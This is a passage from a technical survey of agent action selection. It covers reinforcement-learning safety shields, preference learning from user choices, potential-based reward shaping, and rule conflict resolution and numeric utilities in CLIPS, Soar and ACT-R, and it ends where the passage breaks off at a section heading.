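Heck and colleagues also prove that a shield cannot always be both safe and fully permissive when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof uses a small example that can be pictured as two rooms, each with a lethal door and a harmless door. A coin toss decides which room the agent enters, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. An agent that would take the lethal door in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. Because the shield has information only about the room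 the agent enters, it must either allow both lethal doors, which is unsafe, or block at least one, which interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

Their experiments show how large the difference can be. In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, a shield that evaluated each step separately allowed every action of an agent that pursued reward alone, so the agent reached the bad outcome with probability 0.479, the same as with no shield. In a slippery corridor, a classical zero-risk shield allowed only 2% of such an agent's actions. With a risk limit of 20%, a shield that accounted for the agent's history allowed 97% of them, at a risk of 12.5%.

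However, the share of actions that a shield allows is only a rough guide to how much it reduces reward. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a shield can permit many low-value actions and still exclude the coordinated behaviour that earns the most reward. For example, a car that may do anything except merge has many permitted actions but cannot leave the motorway.

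All of these guarantees assume that the shield's model of the environment is right. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), a shielded agent may break its requirement if the model leaves out a transition that can happen. The lane test that missed the motorcycle had a similar gap. Wrong assumptions can also make a shield so strict that the agent can't finish its task. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a system that repairs its assumptions while the agent runs and weakens the specification only when necessary, so what is permitted is no longer fixed in advance.

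In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) tested shields whose models were learned from data. They used two variants each of three simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When samples were few or moderate in number, agents whose shields used best estimates of the probabilities earned good rewards but often broke the safety limit. Agents whose shields used ranges of plausible probabilities stayed within the limit but earned less until the ranges narrowed. In one variant of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that the researchers could not build a shield. They checked safety on only 15 episodes per evaluation, averaged over three random seeds, so the accompanying proof supports the range-based shields more strongly than the measured rates do.

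A designer can instead put safety into the reward, as a penalty whose weight rises when the agent breaks the limit too often. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that such methods often work well but cannot guarantee safety at any moment, including during learning. Keeping safety separate from the reward therefore has an advantage where harm is serious and the model is good. But choosing a 1% or a 20% limit still means trading risk against reward, and people will disagree about that choice as they do about following distance.

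### Setting weights by hand and by experience

Within the permitted bounds, someone or something still has to set the numbers, and the most direct way is by hand. Rogers and Langley built a route planner that scores each route by a weighted sum of driving time, distance, number of turns and number of intersections, and picks the route with the lowest total. In one version, the user sets the weights with sliders. The ratio of two weights determines how much of one quantity the planner will trade for another. If a turn has 30 times the weight of a second, the planner will accept up to 30 extra seconds to avoid one turn. Rogers and Langley consider setting preferences this way difficult and inconvenient, especially for someone driving.

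Weights on values would be even harder to set by hand. The weight on time to impact in the formula for cruising has to reflect everything that tends to happen after the car cruises, which few people could estimate. For the four drivers, the designers instead set weights on rewards, which each concern a single time step, and let the agents learn the values from experience. This requires a reward on every step, several times a second, which is too often for a passenger to supply them.

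### Learning from a user's choices

An agent can instead infer the weights from what people choose. INCA, a scheduling assistant for emergencies involving hazardous materials, offers its user several candidate schedules. The user picks one to develop further, and the process repeats until the user accepts a schedule. In *Learning User Evaluation Functions for Adaptive Scheduling Assistance*, Gervasio, Iba and Langley (1999) treat each pick as evidence that the user ranks that schedule above the others. INCA then searches for weights that would produce the same ranking.

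It adjusts them with a version of the perceptron algorithm, one of the oldest methods in machine learning. If the current weights already rank the user's choice higher, nothing changes. If they don't, the algorithm moves each weight in proportion to the difference between the two options on that attribute:

w ← w + η (x_chosen − x_rejected)

Here w is the list of weights, each x is the list of attributes of one option, and η is the learning rate. For a planner that minimises cost, the signs are reversed. When a driver prefers a fast route with many turns to a slow one with few, the update raises the weight on time and lowers the weight on turns.

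INCA's users can also give advice at different levels, from a general request to improve the schedule down to particular actions, start times and resources. More detailed advice led to faster learning. Gervasio and colleagues tested the system on four types of synthetic user whose choices follow an evaluation function. That is a good way to check that the method can recover preferences, but real users may be less consistent.

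Rogers and Langley tested a similar method on human subjects. Each subject ranked four routes for each of 20 trips, which gave 120 pairwise preferences per person. The learned weights predicted preferences better than chance for everyone, but far from perfectly. The weights did not fit all the rankings used to train them, so no weighted sum of the four attributes could reproduce those rankings exactly. The subjects may have been inconsistent, or may have cared about things the planner did not measure, such as a particular intersection they disliked.

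Many subjects also ended up with negative exchange rates, so the weights misrepresented what they wanted even though the method had learned to predict their rankings. One subject's weights implied that a route with an extra turn was better only if it was also more than 1,027 feet *longer*. Rogers and Langley blame the training data. Every route offered was the best possible on one attribute, so the subjects had little chance to show that they prefer a shorter route when all else is equal.

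### A passenger who says "slow down"

Shapiro and Gervasio planned to bring this kind of learning to Icarus. They imagined an automated limousine whose passengers can call out "Slow down!", "Change lanes to the right!" or "Go around that guy!" when they dislike what the car is doing. If the requested skill is permitted, the car runs it and adjusts its weights so that the skill would have scored higher than the one it replaced. "Go around" leaves the car to choose left or right, which suits a hierarchy of skills.

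Such corrections could also make the agent retry an option that it had abandoned after a few bad results.

Suppose the car is at its target speed of 66 miles per hour, 120 feet behind a slightly slower car, with 30 seconds to impact. With the invented weights used earlier, cruising scores 13.4, moving left 11.8, moving right 10.2 and slowing down 4.4, so the car cruises. The passenger then says "Slow down!"

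Measuring time in tens of seconds and distance in hundreds of feet keeps the observations on a similar scale. The observations are then 1 for the constant term, 3 for time and 1.2 for distance. The speed difference is zero, so its weights do not change. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent adds 0.1 times each observation to the matching weight for slowing down and subtracts the same amount from the matching weight for cruising.

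| | Cruise, before | Cruise, after | Slow down, before | Slow down, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.4 | 1.3 | 11 | 11.1 |
| Weight on time | 3.0 | 2.7 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Weight on distance | 2.5 | 2.38 | −1.0 | −0.88 |
| **Score** | **13.4** | **12.26** | **4.4** | **5.54** |

One correction narrows the gap between cruising and slowing down from 9 points to 6.7, so the car would still cruise. After a second correction in the same situation, the utility of cruising falls to 11.1 and that of slowing down rises to 6.7. Moving left, which neither correction changed, now has the highest utility at 11.8, so next time the car will change lanes even though the passenger has asked twice for it to slow down. It takes five more corrections, which adjust moving left and slowing down, before the car slows down unprompted.

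The corrections also change what the car does in other situations. At 10 seconds to impact, the car used to move left. After all seven corrections, it slows down there too, by a score of 11.8 to 11.3. The passenger might welcome that, or might have objected only to cruising. The weight on time in the formula for slowing down has also risen from −1.8 to 0.3, so slowing down now scores higher when a collision is further away. This is odd in the same way as the negative exchange rates in the route experiment. With a higher learning rate of 0.4, two corrections would be enough, but each would affect other situations more.

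The corrections also turned the scores from estimates of future reward into numbers that reproduce one passenger's choices. If the agent kept learning from its old reward signal, SHARSHA would move the scores back toward estimates of that reward.

Shapiro and Gervasio made four predictions about the system:

- The probability of a correction will fall steadily as the agent gains experience with the user.
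- It will level off at the best policy that the agent can express within its permitted skills.
- The agent will reach that point after an acceptably small number of corrections.
- Adding more measurements to the formulas will lower the final rate of corrections but slow down the learning.

These were plans, not results. The second prediction follows from separation, since advice can't teach the car a manoeuvre that its program doesn't permit. Shapiro and Gervasio intended to measure disapproval by the rate of corrections and satisfaction by a questionnaire. The questionnaire matters because passengers may also stop correcting a car when they are looking at their phones or have given up on it.

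### Learning from comparisons

A passenger can correct only what the car happens to do. Preference learning instead shows a person two stretches of behaviour, called trajectories, and asks which is better. A common way to turn the answers into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, set out as

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

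where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories. If they are 3 and 2, the model predicts that the person will choose the first about 73% of the time. If they are equal, it predicts 50%. The algorithm looks for a reward function that makes the person's actual answers as probable as possible. It therefore allows for some inconsistency, and it uses every answer, whereas the perceptron learns nothing from an answer that its weights already predict.

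With a linear reward, each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The talk *Learning Objectives and Preferences* describes the possible weights as a solid region and each question as a plane cutting through it, where the answer shows which side the person's weights are on. A question that cuts the region in half is more informative than one that cuts off a corner, so the algorithm should choose its questions rather than ask them at random. In a test where a robot put items on shelves, ten well-chosen questions taught it the task, but after ten random ones it had not yet learned to avoid dropping things.

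The same talk shows how an agent can fail when it learns only one set of weights from people whose preferences differ. A car is about to turn left across traffic when another car approaches. A timid driver stops and an aggressive driver completes the turn, both without crashing. A car that learns a single reward function from both kinds of driver collides with the other vehicle. One remedy is to learn several reward functions at once, but people then have to rank more than two trajectories at a time, because pairwise comparisons do not give enough information to separate the functions.

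Yu and colleagues add that human judgements are biased, and that learning from them may limit an agent to behaviour people can understand. Their alternative also splits the task in two, using pass-fail tests to define success and graded measurements to guide learning towards it. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, their method matched or beat hand-written rewards. But an agent can still fail a test during training, whereas a shield stops the agent before it does harm.

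### Adding guidance without changing the preference

Learning from reward can be very slow when the reward comes only at the end of a task, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, is meant to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up preferring, but it is easy to get wrong.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each lap that took it nearer the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

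Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions. Every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer then adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives 1 in total. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

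Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any measure of how promising the state seems. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. They proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal.

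The reason is that the additional rewards cancel along any path. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. As the path gets longer, discounting shrinks the final term towards zero and leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does next. If the freeway car's current state has a potential of 5, the true value of every permitted skill falls by 5. Values of 11.8, 10.2, 8.0 and 7.4 become 6.8, 5.2, 3.0 and 2.4, and moving left is still best.

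For the bicycle, Klassen gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 also at the goal. A step forward still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3. Going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added anything. Every route from the first position to the goal gains exactly 9, however many steps it takes.

Adding one point to every reward, as in the earlier example, is a special case of this. With γ = 0.9, it is the same as setting the potential to −10 everywhere, because F is then −9 + 10 = 1 on every step.

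Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make the agent prefer a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve optimal policies.

The theorem helps someone tuning an agent distinguish rewards that only guide the agent from those that change what it prefers. The goldfish driver's penalty for changing lanes is not a difference in potential, because a car that moves left and then back again ends up where it started but is penalized twice. The penalty changes what the agent prefers, as its designers intended. A reward for getting nearer to an exit should leave preferences unchanged, and the designer can ensure this by also penalizing the car for moving away.

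The most helpful potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. Designers have to use a rough estimate, because if they knew the true values, the agent would not need to learn. In one of the grid worlds that Klassen describes, each move succeeds 80% of the time, so the estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

The theorem applies to true values, but Icarus uses linear estimates. If the potential depends on the distance to the car ahead, the estimate for every skill has to shift with that distance. A skill whose formula omits distance can shift only by an average amount. The added guidance could then change how the skills rank, and so which one the car chooses.

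## Rule-based selection, and numeric utilities inside Soar and ACT-R

Icarus ranks permitted skills with numbers, but a programmer can also rank them with rules. Rule-based agents usually run on a production system, a program that compares condition-action rules with the current facts and fires (carries out the actions of) those that match. Programmers write most rules one at a time, so several often match at once and call for incompatible actions. The system then has to pick one, a process that Gall and Frühwirth (2014) call conflict resolution in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*.

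### Picking a rule by a fixed scheme

The simplest scheme fires whichever matching rule comes first in the program. Most production systems instead compare the matching rules by one or more of these:

- priority, a rank that the programmer gives each rule;
- recency, which favours the rule that matched the newest facts;
- specificity, which favours the rule with the most conditions.

Systems often apply several selection criteria in sequence. The LispWorks rule system, for example, can keep only the matches with the highest priority, and then only the most recent of those. If several remain, LispWorks does not specify which one fires.

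CLIPS, a programming language for rule-based systems, first orders matched rules by priority, which it calls salience. Its programming guide lists seven strategies for ordering rules of equal salience, including random choice. The default strategy places newly matched rules ahead of those matched earlier. Another, LEX, compares the ages of the facts each rule matched and uses specificity only if the ages are identical.

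Suppose the freeway car comes up behind a slower car while the left lane is clear, so the rule for moving left matches. Before the car acts, a gap opens on the right and the rule for moving right matches too. Under the default strategy, the car moves right because that rule matched last. If the gaps had opened in the opposite order, it would have moved left. Which lane is faster does not affect the choice. According to the CLIPS user's guide, it can be hard to judge which strategy is best even for a specific application. This is unsurprising, because recency and specificity depend on how a rule came to match rather than on what will happen if it fires.

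Priority is more useful, since the programmer can set it with consequences in mind. In an example from *about clips*, a program should print each result as soon as it has one, so the programmer gives the printing rule a higher salience than the others, and it goes to the top of the list whenever it matches. A rule for emergency braking can take precedence over every other driving rule in the same way. The programmer can also trace any choice afterwards by checking which rules matched, which facts they matched and which step of the scheme decided between them.

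The drawback is that the programmer has to anticipate the conflicts. Four rules that can all match together form six pairs, and ten rules form 45. A single priority list settles every pair, but only if the right order is the same in every situation. Otherwise the programmer needs extra rules or conditions. *CLIPS Tutorial 5* recommends salience or "control facts", which only steer the program and don't describe the world.

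Brasoveanu and Dotlačil, in *Reinforcement Learning for Production-based Cognitive Models*, show how learned numeric values can replace goal conditions in ordering rules. Their model simulates a person who sees a string of letters and presses one key if it is a word and another if it is not. It has four rules, which look the string up in memory, press the first key, press the second key and stop. In the original version, each rule had a condition on the current goal state, which kept the rules in order. The researchers removed those four conditions and let an algorithm learn when to fire each rule. With a single word to judge, the task takes 12 decisions, including decisions to wait, and the algorithm needed about 5,000 attempts to learn it. Writing four conditions was easier for such a small task. Learning would be more attractive in a program with hundreds of rules, but the researchers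 left larger models to future work.

Even a complete set of rules doesn't measure how much better one option is than another. "Prefer left over right" is the same rule whether moving left saves a second or a minute. Salience is a number, but only its order matters, so saliences of 100 and 10 have the same effect as saliences of 2 and 1. To make the car accept a rougher ride only when it saves enough time, the programmer has to write a threshold for each combination of roughness and time.

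### Soar's preferences and impasses

Soar, an architecture for general AI agents that dates from the early 1980s, fires all its matching rules in parallel and chooses among skills rather than rules. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that some rules propose skills, others evaluate the proposals, and others carry out the selected skill. Soar's own term for a skill is "operator", which covers both primitive actions and skills made up of smaller ones.

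The advice takes the form of preferences. Soar's manual describes a fixed procedure that examines them in eight steps. An impasse occurs when the procedure can't select anything.

| Step | Preference | What the procedure does | Possible impasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require | Selects a skill that the goal requires | Constraint failure, if there are several such skills or a rule also prohibits the only one |
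| 2 | Acceptable | Collects every skill that a rule has proposed | |
| 3 | Prohibit | Removes skills that are incompatible with the goal | |
| 4 | Reject | Removes skills that a rule has rejected | No change, if nothing remains |
| 5 | Better, worse | Removes any skill that is worse than another candidate | Conflict, if nothing remains |
| 6 | Best | Keeps only the best skills, if there are any | |
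| 7 | Worst | Removes the worst skills, unless all are worst | |
| 8 | Indifferent | Chooses among the remaining skills if all are mutually indifferent | Tie, if they are not |

The procedure stops early if only one skill remains after step 4, 5, 6 or 7. A required skill wins even if another rule rejects it, because the procedure ends before step 4. A prohibition, however, blocks it. If one rule marks moving left as best and another marks slowing down as better than moving left, Soar slows down, because step 5 removes moving left before step 6 looks for the best skill. The manual acknowledges that this is counter-intuitive. The rationale is that a direct comparison of two skills draws on more knowledge than a judgement about one of them.

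Suppose the freeway car ran on Soar. Its rules propose cruising, slowing down, moving left and moving right. A collision is ten seconds away, so one rule rejects cruising. Both neighbouring lanes are clear, so another rule marks each lane change as better than slowing down. Only moving left and moving right remain after step 5. No rule compares them or marks them as indifferent, so the procedure ends in a tie.

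Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a separate workspace where the agent can reason about the choice, again using proposals and preferences. It might simulate moving into each lane, find that a lorry would soon block the left one, and create a preference for the right. That preference resolves the tie, and the substate disappears. Chunking then turns the reasoning into a new rule, so the agent can choose immediately the next time.

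This takes time, and the car has only ten seconds. Laird notes that an agent can monitor the clock in the substate and settle for a poorer choice, or even a random one, if time runs short. Soar's impasse shows the agent and its programmer exactly which knowledge is missing, whereas a production system that falls back on recency does not detect that it lacks a good reason for its choice.

### Numbers that count after the rules

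Soar originally had only symbolic preferences. Nason and Laird's *Soar-RL* describes adding numeric preferences, which associate a number with a skill. Soar considers them only if the symbolic preferences don't determine a single best choice. In the driving example, Soar removed cruising at step 4 and slowing down at step 5, so it couldn't select either one, whatever their numeric preferences.

In the current version of Soar, giving a skill a number also makes it indifferent. If both lane changes have numbers, Soar reaches step 8, finds them mutually indifferent and chooses between them, so no tie occurs. Numbers can therefore prevent deliberation that might have helped. Soar's tutorial recommends indifference only when the programmer knows that neither skill is better, not when the programmer doesn't know which is better. Two untrained values of 0 go against this advice, because they produce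 a random choice when the better skill is not yet known. Laird describes a way around this, in which the agent reasons through an impasse once, chunking stores the resulting evaluation as a numeric rule, and experience then adjusts the number.

Several rules can each give a number to the same skill, and Soar adds them up. Suppose one rule gives moving left 3 because the lane is empty and another gives it −1 because it involves changing lanes, for a sum of 2. Moving right gets 2 for a nearly empty lane and the same −1, for a sum of 1. Soar doesn't simply take the higher sum. Nason and Laird's version chooses at random, using the Boltzmann formula:

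P(i) = exp(Sᵢ/T) / [exp(S₁/T) + exp(S₂/T) + …]

Here Sᵢ is the sum for skill i, and the temperature T controls how random the choice is. With two skills and a temperature of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The car moves left with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, and otherwise moves right.

Adding the same amount to both sums leaves these probabilities unchanged. Doubling both sums raises the probability of moving left to 88%, though it would not change the behavior of an agent that always took the higher sum. The temperature determines how much the scale of the sums matters. At a temperature of 0.2, the car moves left more than 99% of the time. At 25, the default in current versions, the sums have little effect, and the car moves left 51% of the time.

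Unlike Icarus's rule of always taking the highest estimate, the random element lets the agent keep trying skills that have done badly so far. But the agent would be experimenting more than a quarter of the time, which a passenger might not want. Nason and Laird planned to have Soar lower the temperature as the agent became more certain of its values.

A programmer also has to check which formula is in use. According to Soar's *decide* page, the default is a different method, which Soar calls "softmax". It weights a random choice by the numbers, but ignores them all if any is zero or negative. With sums of 5 and −1, the agent would pick each skill half the time. When the agent is learning from reward, the manual recommends switching to the Boltzmann method or to one that usually takes the highest value.

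### How Soar adjusts its numbers

Soar's learning method, described in the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of its manual, is close to that of Icarus. The programmer writes rules whose only action is to give a proposed skill a number. The skill's value is the sum of the numbers from all such rules that match. Soar can adjust this value with SARSA, the update that SHARSHA extends.

The manual works through an example with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.9. Two rules give a skill the numbers 2.3 and −1, so its value is 1.3. The agent runs it, receives a reward of 1 and selects a second skill with a value of 0.5. The change is

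0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045

Soar divides this equally between the two rules, whose numbers are now 2.3225 and −0.9775 and add up to a new value of 1.345. Each rule acts as a feature that is either present or absent, and its number is the weight on that feature. An Icarus agent can multiply a weight by a distance of 120 feet, whereas a Soar agent needs one rule for "under 100 feet", another for "100 to 200 feet" and so on. This lets the programmer choose the distances at which the value changes, but it requires many more rules. Soar can generate them from a template as new situations arise.

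Soar reads rewards from a place in the agent's working memory on every cycle and doesn't track which ones it has already counted. If the programmer leaves a reward of 1 there for five cycles, the agent receives a total reward of 5.

Nason and Laird tested the method on a river-crossing puzzle in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. The agent received 1 for solving the puzzle, −1 for breaking the rule and 0 for any other move. It started with no knowledge of which moves were good and usually succeeded by the end of 500 runs. Nason and Laird then added one symbolic preference, which marked undoing the previous move as worst. The longest runs had been plotted on a scale of up to 250 moves, and now fit on a scale of up to 50. As with the structured freeway program, a little hand-written knowledge made learning much faster.

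Their second test shows more clearly what numbers add to rules. A simulated creature moves around a board, earning 10 for eating bonus food, 5 for normal food and 0 for entering an empty cell. One agent learned values of 50.12 for bonus food, 29.38 for normal food and 5.66 for empty cells. Another had symbolic preferences for bonus food over normal food and normal food over empty cells. The two performed identically because the first agent used its learned values only to rank its moves, and they put the cells in the same order as the rules.

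A third agent also learned values for the cells it could reach on its second move, and did slightly but consistently better. In one situation, all four neighbouring cells were empty, with a value of 14.5 each. Going east led towards normal food, which added −6.6, and going west led towards a wall, which added −13.8. The sums were 7.9 and 0.7, so east was better. The rules for the first move couldn't have distinguished the two. A programmer could have written another symbolic rule for this case, but the agent learned 56 two-step values, and ranking that many by hand would be tedious. Because the values were added, the agent also didn't have to learn a separate number for each of the 168 combinations of first and second move.

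### ACT-R's probability, goal value and cost

ACT-R fires one rule at a time, roughly every 50 milliseconds, and uses numeric utility from the start to select it. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) attributes many of the differences between the architectures to their purposes. Researchers built ACT-R mainly to model how people think, so they judge its choices by their resemblance to human choices, including mistakes.

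Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, give the older definition of a rule's utility:

U = PG − C + noise

P is the estimated probability of achieving the current goal if the rule fires, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost. G and C are usually in seconds. Modellers can think of G as the time the person would be willing to spend on the goal, and usually set it to 20. ACT-R learns P and C from the rule's past uses. P is the number of successes divided by the number of uses, and C is the total time from firing the rule to success or failure, divided by the number of uses.

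Suppose two rules match. The careful rule succeeds 90% of the time and takes 5 seconds, and the quick rule succeeds 60% of the time and takes 1 second. The table leaves out the noise.

| Rule | P | C | Utility at G = 20 | Utility at G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 5 | 18 − 5 = **13** | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Quick | 0.6 | 1 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 6 − 1 = **5** |

Lowering the goal's value from 20 to 10 reverses the choice, although the reliability and speed of both rules stay the same. The careful rule adds 0.3 to the probability of success but takes 4 seconds longer, so it is the better choice only if the goal is worth more than 4 / 0.3, or about 13.3 seconds. A priority list would need a separate rule to reproduce this switch, and someone would have to work out the threshold.

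Belavkin and Ritter (2004), in *OPTIMIST*, cite evidence that higher payoffs lead people to favour options that are more likely to succeed, which modellers have reproduced by raising G. They object to keeping G constant, since a goal may become less valuable as a person gets bored or anxious. Their own method drops G and compares the time spent per success. The careful rule takes 5 / 0.9, or 5.6 seconds, and the quick rule takes 1 / 0.6, or 1.7 seconds, so the quick rule is better whatever the goal is worth. This method is sensible when a person can simply try again after a failure, but it would be a poor way to choose how to overtake a lorry, where a failure could be fatal.

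Noise makes ACT-R's choices probabilistic. Anderson and colleagues give a formula of the same form as Soar's, with a noise parameter of about 0.5 in place of the temperature. At that setting, ACT-R picks the careful rule about 98% of the time when G is 20 and about 12% of the time when G is 10. They also modelled an experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one button lit up 90% of the time. The best policy is to choose that button every time. With enough practice, the model would choose it 86% of the time, much as people tend to match their guesses to the odds.

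Belavkin and Ritter also criticise ACT-R's constant noise level. An ACT-R model of mice learning which of two doors to use fitted the data for the first five days, but then made more errors than the mice. Lower noise would have fixed the fit for the later days but spoiled it for the earlier ones.

### The later update from reward

Newer versions of ACT-R replace the counts with a running estimate. Gall and Frühwirth give the update for the nth use of rule i as

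Uᵢ(n) = Uᵢ(n−1) + α[Rᵢ(n) − Uᵢ(n−1)]

where α is the learning rate and Rᵢ(n) is the reward minus the time between selecting the rule and receiving the reward. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the last one. Suppose the reward is 20, the learning rate is 0.2, and two rules with utilities of 10 fired 5 seconds and 1 second before it. Their effective rewards are 15 and 19, so their utilities rise to 11 and 11.8.

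The estimate moves towards the average effective reward. If success earns G and failure earns 0, that average is PG − C, so the old utility is a special case of the new one. The new version can also give different rewards for different degrees of success, and it adapts faster to change because recent results count for more. After 90 successes in 100 uses, ten failures in a row lower the old version's estimate of P only from 0.90 to 0.82. In the new version, with a learning rate of 0.2, ten new rewards replace 89% of the previous utility estimate.

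*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) credits ACT-R's learned utility with separating whether a rule applies from how desirable it is. Nason and Laird present this separation as an advantage of Soar. The two are distinct in ACT-R, but in both versions a rule has one utility wherever it matches, so the programmer has to split the rule for the utility to vary with the situation. Without a split, a rule for moving left has the same utility whether a lorry is 200 or 40 feet ahead. In Soar, different rules can give the skill different numbers in the two cases, and all the rules that contribute to a choice share the credit.

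### Four ways of counting success

Gray, Schoelles and Sims used the older utility in *Learning to Choose the Most Effective Strategy* to model how people choose between looking and remembering. In their Blocks World task, people copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen. Grey covers hid the pattern, the supply of blocks and the workspace, and people could open only one at a time. There were three groups of 18 people. The pattern opened immediately for one group, after 0.4 seconds for another and after 3.2 seconds for the last.

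The researchers counted how many blocks people placed correctly after their first look at the pattern, using trials 25 to 48, by which time most had settled on a strategy. The longer the delay, the more people relied on memory. They placed an average of about 4.2 blocks at the longest delay, 1.84 more than with no delay.

The model had eight strategies, which differed only in how many blocks they tried to memorise per look. After each look, it placed blocks until it could remember no more, updated the utility of the strategy it had used, and chose again. The researchers ran the same model with four ways of counting success and failure:

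| Method | What raises P | What lowers P | What the cost is divided by | Error | Rise in blocks with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Any round that places a block | A round that places none | Rounds | 2.26 | None |
| Success-weighted | Each block placed | Nothing | Blocks placed | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| All-weighted | Each block placed | Each block memorised but not placed | Blocks memorised | 0.60 | 0.66 |
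| Mixed-weighted | Each block placed | Each block memorised but not placed | Blocks placed | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human averages, in blocks. An example with invented times shows why the results differ so much. Suppose that memorising and placing one block takes 4 seconds, and memorising and placing three takes 9. Trying to memorise eight takes 15 seconds, but the model then remembers only three. With G at 20, the utilities are:

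| Method | Memorise 1, place 1 | Memorise 3, place 3 | Memorise 8, place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | **16** | 11 | 5 |
| Success-weighted | 16 | **17** | 15 |
| All-weighted | 16 | **17** | 5.6 |
| Mixed-weighted | 16 | **17** | 2.5 |

Under the default method, every strategy that places at least one block counts as a complete success, so P is 1 for all of them. The model therefore chose the quickest, which was to place one block per look. A longer delay couldn't change this, because it adds the same number of seconds to every strategy and lowers all their utilities equally. Once the model divides the time by the number of blocks, a delay matters more to a strategy that looks often. In the example, adding 3.2 seconds widens the utility lead of three blocks per look over one from 1 point to about 3 under the other methods.

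The success-weighted method does not penalise forgetting, so strategies that try to memorise too many blocks score almost as well as realistic ones. With this method, the model consistently placed more blocks than people did. The all-weighted method penalises forgetting through P but partly offsets the penalty by lowering the cost. If the model memorises six blocks and remembers only one, it stops early, but the method still divides the short time by six. The mixed-weighted method removes that advantage, and its results came closest to the human data.

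With the same equation, rules and other settings, the model either looked once per block or held several blocks in memory, depending on what the researchers counted as a success. The default definition of success was wrong for this task. Because someone has to define success before an agent can estimate its probability, a rule's utility depends on that definition as much as on the agent's experience.

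The experiment is weaker evidence that the mixed-weighted method is right in general. Gray and colleagues devised the alternatives after the default had failed, and judged them on the same data. Even the best one produced less than half the human response to delay. They don't consider their model adequate, and suspect that its memory is too good over long intervals. They first considered changing G, so that a goal worth 24 would give 3 for each block, but ACT-R applied one value of G to every rule. The later update would allow this, since a modeller can set the reward according to the number of blocks placed.

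### Numbers that decide and numbers that break ties

In ACT-R, any matching rule can win if its utility is high enough. This lets the architecture trade a few seconds against a small change in the probability of success, but it makes prohibitions hard to express. With the noise at 0.5, a rule that scores 2 points less than its only rival fires about 1.8% of the time. If the two rules competed every 50 milliseconds, the lower-scoring one would fire about once every three seconds. A modeller who wants to prevent an action entirely in some situation has to write that into the rule's conditions, because a low utility only makes the action rarer.

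The two architectures also differ in how quickly a newly learned rule takes effect. ACT-R can combine two rules that fire in succession into one faster rule. In the version that Anderson and colleagues describe, the new rule starts with an estimated probability of success of 0. Each time ACT-R recreates the rule, this estimate closes about 5% of the remaining gap to the first original rule's estimate, so it takes about 14 repetitions to get halfway. This gradual increase protects the model from a bad new rule. In Soar, a rule learned by chunking can affect the next choice.

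Soar uses numbers to choose only among skills that the symbolic preferences leave tied, an arrangement close to lexicographic order. A programmer can therefore use rules to prevent collisions from the start and leave the rest to learning, which Laird argues makes learning both faster and less dangerous. But learning can't override a bad rule. Suppose a programmer marks moving left as better than moving right, and the left lane later turns out to be full of lorries. Soar updates a skill's number whenever the agent selects that skill, so the number for moving left might fall to −20, while the number for moving right stays at its initial 0 because the car never tries it. The car still moves left every time, and the agent's own rules can't detect the problem, because Soar doesn't let rules test the numbers stored in preference memory.

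## Goal-based selection, and goals that carry utilities

Rules rank skills directly, whereas an agent given a goal must find a skill that achieves it. The standard method is means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon introduced around 1960. The agent looks for a skill whose effects include the unmet goal. If the skill's conditions hold, the agent runs it. If they don't, the unmet condition becomes a subgoal, and the agent looks for a skill that achieves it. The agent stops when the original goal holds.

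Icarus changed to goal-based selection in about 2005, a year after Choi and colleagues described a version that chose skills by expected value. *Learning Recursive Control Programs from Problem Solving* (Langley and Choi, 2006) describes an agent that stores its higher-level skills under the goals they achieve and chooses among them without estimating reward.

### Working backwards from an unmet goal

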